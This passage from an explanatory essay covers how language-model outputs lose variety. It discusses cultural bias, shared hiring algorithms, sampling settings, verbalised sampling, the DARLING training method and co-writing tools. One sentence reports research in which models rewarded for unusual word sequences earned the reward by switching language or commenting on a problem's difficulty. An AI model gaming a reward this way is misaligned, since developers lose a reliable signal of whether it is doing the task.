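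Evidence from newer models is more mixed. *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) found that models' judgements on personal and bioethical questions cluster around WEIRD values, but that their attitudes to political violence are more dispersed. MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* reports a study of eight models and 170 countries, which found that newer models reproduce the similarities and differences between cultures better than older ones. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* reports that newer models give more diverse information than older ones, but less diverse information than web searches do. The lean towards WEIRD values therefore persists on some subjects, but results from GPT-3.5 are a poor guide to how large it is now.

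### The benefits of a common standard

Sourati and colleagues accept that too much diversity makes it harder to communicate and coordinate. An appointment on "4/3" is in March for some readers and April for others. An assistant that made everyone write "4 March" would remove variety that few people would miss. Companies also want every customer who asks about a refund to get the same answer. In Thejaswi and colleagues' model of writers and assistants, shared assistance makes writers more alike but may also make each one easier to understand.

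A standard style can also protect people from prejudice. Some employers think less of applicants who write in a dialect or make mistakes typical of second-language speakers, and a polished letter gives these employers less to object to. It may also reveal less about the applicant's age, gender or politics. But the prejudice remains, and the applicants whose letters need the most polishing give up the most of their own style. If most applicants polish their letters, the unpolished ones may stand out more. In a letter to a sister, the same edit can be a loss, because she wants the letter to sound like the person she knows.

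### Does the wish to stand out protect variety?

Some theories of culture suggest that homogenisation limits itself. *The Hunt Opinion Model* explains the sociologist Georg Simmel's argument that fashion depends on some people seeming worth imitating. Once the imitators catch up, those people move on to something else. If chatbots filled wedding speeches with the idea that time is a tailor, speakers who wanted to stand out would drop it.

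This protection is stronger where being different is an advantage. *The Role of the Learner in the Cultural Evolution of Vocalizations* simulates animals that learn their calls from each other. When animals with rare calls were more likely to have offspring, novelty seekers took over the population and calls stayed more varied. When common calls were an advantage, novelty seekers did not spread. A novelist probably gains more from being unusual than someone writing to their landlord.

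But people can only avoid what they know to be common, and chatbot users can't see each other's answers the way they can see each other's clothes. This may help explain why college applicants' essays came to express more similar ideas after ChatGPT's release, even though applicants have good reason to stand out. Someone who asks a chatbot for an unusual idea may get the same one as everyone else who asked. Spiegeloog describes a similar paradox in which people who reject the mainstream end up with the same "unique" look.

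Fashions can also keep changing without producing much variety at any one time. *Modeling fashion as an emergent collective behavior of bored individuals* simulates 200 people who repeatedly choose colours and grow bored. Their choices eventually cover the whole range evenly, but at any given time one colour is overrepresented. *The Logic of Fashion Cycles* (Acerbi, Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2012) shows that fads can arise even if nobody seeks status, as long as people copy each other's preferences as well as their choices. In its simulations, whatever spreads quickly also disappears quickly. A phrase that a chatbot uses often might go out of fashion in the same way, and another might replace it.

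People's own preferences might be a more stable source of resistance. Acerbi and De Courson (2025), in *Weak individual preferences stabilize culture*, model individual preferences together with social influence that favours no particular choice. Even weak preferences determined where the culture settled in three of the four cases they studied. This is reassuring if people slightly prefer their own ways of saying things. But an assistant that usually suggests a river favours a particular choice. If its suggestions act like a weak preference shared by all its users, the same mathematics implies that they could determine where the culture settles.

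### Who loses when outputs move towards the majority?

Small groups lose most of their share when a model exaggerates what is already common. Suppose 90% of the stories in a model's training data feature one kind of family and 10% feature another. If post-training squares these probabilities and rescales them, as in the earlier example of typicality bias, the shares become 98.8% and 1.2%. People in the majority may not notice that their share has risen by about a tenth, but the minority has lost nearly nine tenths of its share.

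Rios-Sialer (2026) argues in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that homogenisation harms minorities first but also leaves everyone else worse off, because unusual cases are often the most informative. Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, for a love story about a nurse. By default, it wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening made the nurse a man, more of the stories featured same-sex couples. Even when a story began with a nurse "and his partner", the model sometimes twisted the plot to make the nurse a woman.

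Stories set in a hundred different hospitals could score well on a general measure of variety and still not help a male nurse looking for a character like himself. Rios-Sialer therefore argues that diversity is meaningful only in context, and that the people affected should help decide which differences to measure. Which differences they choose matters because a change can improve one kind of representation and worsen another. For example, making more of the nurses men would correct the gender imbalance, but it could also strengthen the stereotype that male nurses are gay.

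The experiment used one prompt and one model, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how common the problem is. Rios-Sialer also warns that narrower stories could eventually shrink people's ability to imagine alternatives, but this is conjecture.

### When everyone relies on the same judgement

Even when a question has only one right answer, it helps if different sources make different mistakes. A second medical opinion is worth little if both doctors consult the same model, because an error in the first opinion will probably recur in the second.

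The same problem arises when institutions decide about people. Suppose 100,000 qualified people each apply to five employers, and every employer wrongly rejects 10% of them. The table compares how many people get each number of wrong rejections when the employers judge independently and when they all use the same model.

| Wrong rejections per person | Independent judgements | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
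| 0 | 59,049 | 90,000 |
| 1 | 32,805 | 0 |
| 2 | 7,290 | 0 |
| 3 | 810 | 0 |
| 4 | 45 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 10,000 |

The employers make 50,000 wrong rejections in both cases. Independent errors affect 41% of the applicants, but nearly all of them still have other employers to turn to. Only 10% are wrongly rejected when the employers share a model, but every employer rejects them. Even if the five decisions coincide for only a tenth of the applicants and are independent for the rest, about 1,000 people are rejected everywhere, compared with one when all the decisions are independent.

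In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in real data from pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants for 156 employers using online games. Its models are not language models. The records cover about 4.2 million applications between 2018 and 2022, and the software recommended against 41.8% of them. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten. If the recommendations had been independent, each with a 41.8% chance of being negative, the figure would have been about 0.02%, although the real rate differed between positions.

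Part of the overlap arose because some models screened applicants for several companies and pymetrics reused a person's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could affect many applications. The data can't show which rejections were mistakes. When Bommasani and colleagues simulated every applicant's results for every position, each applicant got a recommendation from at least one model. But applicants would have needed to apply for 25 positions to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

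The burden also differed by race. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. This is above 0.8, the level below which US guidance treats a statistically significant gap as a sign of possible discrimination. But when the researchers tested positions separately, about 11% fell below that standard for Black applicants, and those positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications.

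Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question whether a shared algorithm leaves more people without work. If the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people who miss out. For example, if two firms each hire one of three candidates and every ranking is equally likely, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of missing out, whether or not the firms share a ranking. A given candidate comes last, and so misses out, in two of the six possible shared rankings, and misses out in 12 of the 36 possible combinations of separate rankings.

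In the example of the five employers, this reply means that although independent judgements let 9,999 more people pass at least one screening, any of them who get a job take it from someone else. The reply doesn't apply where places are unlimited. If five banks share a faulty fraud check, for example, more people will be unable to open an account anywhere than if the banks made errors at the same rate but independently.

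The reply also leaves open who misses out. Hedden and Raghavan show that sharing an algorithm can make it more or less likely that a whole group misses out, depending on how biased the available algorithms are. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that correlated biases in language models lead to unequal rates of exclusion in hiring. However, auditors may find it easier to detect discrimination in a single algorithm than in the combined effect of many.

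Hedden and Raghavan are more convinced by the objection that a single algorithm wastes information. Several algorithms of similar quality can detect different strengths in a candidate, just as the five people's errors about the jar cancelled out. A single algorithm also tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate, so employers learn less about unusual ones. A shared system that combined many different algorithms could do as well as separate ones, or better, though it is unclear whether this is practical. It would also need algorithms that make different mistakes, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' errors are strongly correlated.

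## What increases variety, and what does it cost?

The easiest way to get more varied answers is to change the prompt, which any user can do. Other methods require access to a model's settings, control over its training or a redesigned product.

### Rewording the request

Schaeffer and colleagues compared the request "Write a metaphor about [topic]" with five other wordings, which they chose before collecting any answers. One only added the word "creative". Another asked for an original metaphor without clichés, a third suggested drawing on an unexpected domain, a fourth addressed the model as a poet known for startling imagery, and the fifth told the model to work out what most models would write and do something different. Fifteen models answered each wording 50 times on each of 12 topics.

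All five wordings spread the answers' embeddings more widely. One measure, effective rank, resembles the Vendi score and estimates how many independent directions the answers vary in. The poet prompt raised it from 17 to 29 for a single model's answers, and from 44 to 120 for all the models' answers combined. Longer answers can't explain the gain, because the poet prompt produced the shortest ones.

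The ideas changed less. A language model sorted the answers by core idea, and under the strongest wordings the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. These figures are also uncertain because the share of answers the labelling model couldn't classify rose from 20% to 39–45%. Some of these may contain new ideas, and others may be too obscure to contain any. Schaeffer and colleagues did not establish whether the reworded answers were better or worse.

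A company can also reword requests automatically, so that identical requests reach the model as different text. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tried this with four small models on five open-ended survey tasks. Random paraphrasing raised the entropy of the answers by 0.98 on average, which multiplies the effective number of answers by about 2.7. The gain was largest where the original wording had produced nearly the same answer every time. Changing only the spacing, punctuation and opening words had almost no effect. Jiang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from paraphrasing, but they used different models and measured average similarity.

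### Changing how the software draws

Raising the temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be chosen, but it has little effect when a model assigns almost all the probability to one answer. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls.

To see why temperature doesn't fix this, suppose the model's log-probabilities for A and B differ by $g$. At temperature $t$, the odds of A over B are $e^{g/t}$. Odds of 7 to 3 therefore require

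$$t = \frac{g}{\ln(7/3)}$$

On some of their tasks the gap was about 14, which would require a temperature of about 16.5, but the highest setting available was 2. Even the smallest gap they measured, 3.75, would require a temperature of 4.4. Such high temperatures would also make thousands of irrelevant tokens plausible, so the model would often write nonsense.

To prevent this, several methods remove improbable tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to at least $p$. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the highest token probability. None of these methods adds an option the model lacked. They can increase variety only indirectly, by making a higher temperature usable.

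The order in which the software applies temperature and min-p can determine whether any variety remains. In the first section's example, a model gives "river" a probability of 0.8, and "thief" and "weaver" 0.1 each. With min-p set to 0.2, the threshold is 0.16, so the software removes "thief" and "weaver", and changing the temperature afterwards can't restore them. If the software applies a temperature of 2 first, the probabilities become 0.59, 0.21 and 0.21. The threshold is then 0.12, and all three options remain.

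Researchers dispute whether min-p adds variety. Nguyen and colleagues, who introduced the method, reported that people rated its output higher than top-p's. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the ratings and found that the original paper had left out the third of them that covered ordinary sampling, which has no truncation. They compared min-p with top-p and ordinary sampling on quality and diversity at three temperatures, making 12 comparisons. Min-p was significantly better in five, but after they corrected for the number of tests, it was significantly better only in one comparison of quality, at a temperature of 3.

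Nguyen and colleagues then ran a second study, this time applying temperature before truncation. Min-p again did better than the other methods in some settings, but its quality and diversity scores were both lower there than in other settings. Someone who wanted the best and most varied text would therefore choose a setting where min-p had no advantage. The first study had only 53 raters, too few to rule out a small benefit, but there is little evidence of a large one.

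This dispute affects what we can conclude from *Artificial Hivemind*. Jiang and colleagues found that answers remained similar under min-p, and originally concluded that developers needed to change training. If min-p doesn't increase variety in the first place, we can't tell from this result whether other methods could.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalised sampling, which Zhang and colleagues developed in response to typicality bias, combines a different prompt with a different kind of draw:

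1. The user, or software acting for them, asks the model for several answers, usually five, and a probability for each.
2. The model writes the list. For a metaphor about time, it might give a river 0.5, a thief 0.2, and a weaver, a candle and a tailor 0.1 each.
3. The software draws one answer at random, using the probabilities as weights. Users can also read the whole list and choose for themselves.

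In the first step, one can also ask only for answers with a probability below a threshold, such as 0.10. On one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower thresholds gave more varied answers.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the method works because the most typical reply depends on the request. For "tell me a joke about coffee", it is one familiar joke, while for a request for five jokes with probabilities, it is a varied list. A model that always gives the most typical reply can therefore still produce variety.

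Verbalised sampling raised the embedding diversity of poems, stories and jokes to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level from ordinary requests. People also rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

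For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list, but for poems and stories, most of it came from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that probabilities added little on simple questions with many valid answers. Over 100 answers, they raised coverage of valid answers from 92% to 94% with Llama 8B but lowered it from 93% to 87% with GPT-4o.

These tests count every answer on a list. Someone who wants one poem benefits only if they or the software pick from the list in a way that varies between users. If every list starts with a river poem and everyone takes the first item, they all still get a river poem. The user also waits for five poems and may discard four.

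Verbalised sampling lowered the quality of creative writing, but less for larger models, and a version in which the model reasons before listing its answers improved the larger models' writing. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. *Sample What You Say* (2026) tested the method on a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that it reduced the error in matching target distributions by at most 12%.

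Varied output can also be more useful for training other models. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 maths questions each, then trained smaller models on them. Across three maths tests, the smaller models averaged 36.1% when trained on questions from verbalised sampling, 30.6% when trained on questions requested one at a time, and 32.8% without this extra training. Training on the repetitive questions therefore made the models worse.

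### Models that can describe a distribution but not sample from it

The random draw in the third step should happen outside the model, because models are poor at choosing randomly. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of the calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52%.

They then tested ten kinds of prompt on five tasks like the one with A and B. They measured error as total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. Eight of the prompts asked for one answer at a time, some with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning, and had average errors of 0.43 to 0.52. The other two asked for the whole distribution at once, and their error was 0.03.

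The 0.03 is less impressive than it looks because the prompts stated the target, so the model only had to repeat it. In a harder test, GPT-4o had to estimate how people had answered 100 questions from American opinion surveys. The error was 0.46 when it answered as 100 fictional people, one at a time, and 0.22 when it described the whole population's answers in a single call. Descriptions were also more accurate on the 25 questions that the model described worst. *BehaviorBench* (2026) likewise found that described distributions tended to be more accurate than simulated ones across nine tasks.

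A model can therefore have learned that people's answers vary and still give nearly the same answer each time. Verbalised sampling uses that information, and the software supplies the randomness. But as with the birthday poems, a random draw restores variety across users without making the result closer to what any one user wanted.

### Can prompts repair what training removed?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", that is, by changing only how people use a finished model. Their experiments don't support such a broad claim, because the only such change they tested was turning off the models' reasoning. They did not try rewording requests or verbalised sampling.

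Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly by having different versions of a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model continue poems. After preference training, the model kept 24% of the base model's diversity with ordinary requests and 67% with verbalised sampling, so prompting can recover much of what was lost.

Prompts did not recover all of the lost variety. Even with verbalised sampling, the diversity score fell from 45% for the base model to around 30% after fine-tuning. Some of the missing variety was probably incoherent text not worth recovering, but the results for reworded metaphors suggest that prompts are better at making a model's most common idea less frequent than at adding new ones. Karouzos and colleagues are right that training determines what a model does by default, and most users will never write a special prompt. But as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, a company can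 add such a prompt itself without retraining the model.

### Rewarding different answers during training

Developers can also change what training rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards an answer for being both good and different from the model's other answers.

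For each prompt, the model writes $n$ answers, eight in the main experiments. A classifier trained on human judgements decides which of them mean the same thing. The diversity of answer $y_i$ is the share of the other answers that differ from it:

$$\text{Div}(y_i) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} d(y_i,y_j)$$

Here $d$ is 1 if two answers differ in meaning and 0 if they don't. DARLING multiplies this score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, by the quality score $r(y_i)$ from a reward model. It then subtracts the average for the group:

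$$r_D(y_i) = r(y_i)\times \text{Div}(y_i), \qquad A_i = r_D(y_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} r_D(y_j)$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and the others less probable. Suppose a model writes six good metaphors about a river, one good metaphor about a thief and one clumsy metaphor about a weaver.

| | Quality | Diversity | Quality × diversity | $A_i$ with quality alone | $A_i$ with DARLING |
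|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each river | 0.8 | 2/7 | 0.23 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Thief | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 | −0.01 | +0.42 |
| Weaver | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.51 | −0.08 |

When training rewards only quality, the river becomes more common because it scores slightly higher than the thief. With DARLING, training favours the thief but still discourages the weaver, whose diversity doesn't make up for its low quality. As the thief becomes more common, its diversity score falls and so does its advantage.

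The full objective, which training maximises on average over prompts, is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big]$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares the new and old probabilities of token $t$ in answer $i$. The clip removes the incentive to move that ratio further than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in a single update, which keeps training stable. The term $|y_i|$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens, and the last term is the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

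Li and colleagues further trained the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 prompts from WildChat. The table compares DARLING with ordinary reinforcement learning and with Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), which trains on pairs of answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers to those of a fixed reference model.

| | Distinct answers per prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
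| Before this training | 5.28 | 32% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.08 | 49% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 44% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning improved quality but removed more than half of the variety. DARLING improved quality further and kept the variety. In a 70-billion-parameter model, it raised the number of distinct answers from 2.95 to 4.26. When asked four times where to shop for a leather wallet, that model recommended Amazon every time before training, and Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy afterwards.

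The classifier used in DARLING's training learned from the same human judgements as the one used to test for distinct answers, so the test may overstate DARLING's benefit. Competition maths provides a more independent check. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, DARLING raised the share of problems that two Qwen models solved at the first attempt by 3.5 and 1.9 percentage points. The share they solved at least once in 128 attempts rose by 7.6 and 10.2 points, which suggests that they tried more kinds of solution.

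The method did not improve the win rate on a set of hard prompts, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored 31% with DARLING and 34% with ordinary reinforcement learning, a difference within the margin of error. The measure of diversity also matters. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual word sequences instead of different meanings, models solving maths problems often earned the reward by switching language or commenting on how hard the problem was.

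Much of DARLING's gain in variety depends on removing a step from ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind, which divides $A_i$ by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That division can make a tiny difference in score count as much as a large one. Restoring it cut DARLING's distinct answers from 5.49 to 3.35. Removing the division without rewarding diversity gave only 2.28, so the method needs both changes.

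Other methods intervene at different points in training:

- DivPO uses the most unusual of the good answers as the preferred example, and the least varied answer as the rejected one.
- Spectrum Tuning trains on many valid answers, and Creative Preference Optimization (CRPO) rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness, according to *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*.
- *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) adds special tokens that steer the model towards different kinds of answer, and *PRISM* (2026) also trains models to produce variety on demand.
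- *Sample What You Say* trains a model to draw from the distributions it states. This cut its small model's error from about 0.59 to 0.38, a much larger improvement than verbalised sampling made.

All of these methods change how varied a model's answers are. None gives the model more information about what a particular user means.

### Interfaces that ask more of the writer

Product designers can make the user contribute more. In *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing*, Arnold and Kim (2025) propose judging a tool by the ratio of new information it produces to information the user puts in. The ratio is high for a chatbot that turns one sentence into an essay. Arnold and Kim built two tools designed to keep the ratio low.

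In the first tool, the user asks a chatbot to revise a text but has to type out the chatbot's reply, while predictive text suggests the next few words. In one example, an editor revising a Wikipedia article about a book sees the suggestions "a revolutionary", "an innovative" and "a groundbreaking". All three exaggerate, so the editor stops to work out what is notable about the book and types "a structured" instead. The second tool highlights places in a finished draft where the writer might change direction. The writer can hover over a word to see an alternative, but has to make the edit themselves.

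The second tool seems better suited to preserving what someone meant to say, because it appears after they have written something. The film reviewers also kept the ideas they already had. But Arnold and Kim evaluated both tools only informally, on themselves and a few other people. They didn't test whether different people's texts became more varied, or whether writers felt more ownership. They also acknowledge that someone could tap through the predictions without thinking.

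Tools that offer several options have had more testing. Buschek and colleagues measured the sense of authorship but not variety across people. Doshi and Hauser measured variety but couldn't tell whether offering five story ideas preserved more of it than offering one. Neither study deliberately made the options differ from one another. Five metaphors about rivers give a writer little choice, but metaphors about a river, a thief and a tailor might help the writer notice which one fits. That benefit is plausible but would need its own experiment.

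Asking users what they want before inferring it has the clearest connection to deliberate expression, because users have to supply the missing information. There is evidence that PersonaMail's drafts suited users better than Gemini's did, but no evidence that different people's emails became more varied.

### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | Who can apply it | Main cost | Effect on quality | What it adds |
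|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompt | Users, or companies on their behalf | A few extra words | Not established | Variation, unless users add details of their own |
| Higher temperature | Developers, and users with access to the setting | Almost nothing | Falls if the temperature is too high | Variation |
| Verbalised sampling | Users, or companies on their behalf | Several answers for each one used | Some loss, smaller in larger models | Variation, or a choice if users see the list |
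| DARLING | Model developers | Retraining and a reliable classifier | Better on most tests | Variation |
| Tools that require input | Product designers | Users' time | Mostly untested | Potentially the user's own meaning |

For brainstorming, variation may be all the user needs. Someone naming a café can ask for 20 names with a probability for each, ignore the most likely ones and pick one they like. Training the model is a better remedy for people who never ask for variety, but only a developer can do that.

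Variation alone is of little use in a message to a friend. A random draw might give Omar an unusual birthday greeting for his friend Lena that has nothing to do with her. If he writes "wish Lena a happy 40th and tell her I still have her saucepan", even an ordinary chatbot can write a message that differs from other people's and says what he meant. But he has to think of the saucepan first, and a tool could help by asking what he remembers about Lena before it writes the message.
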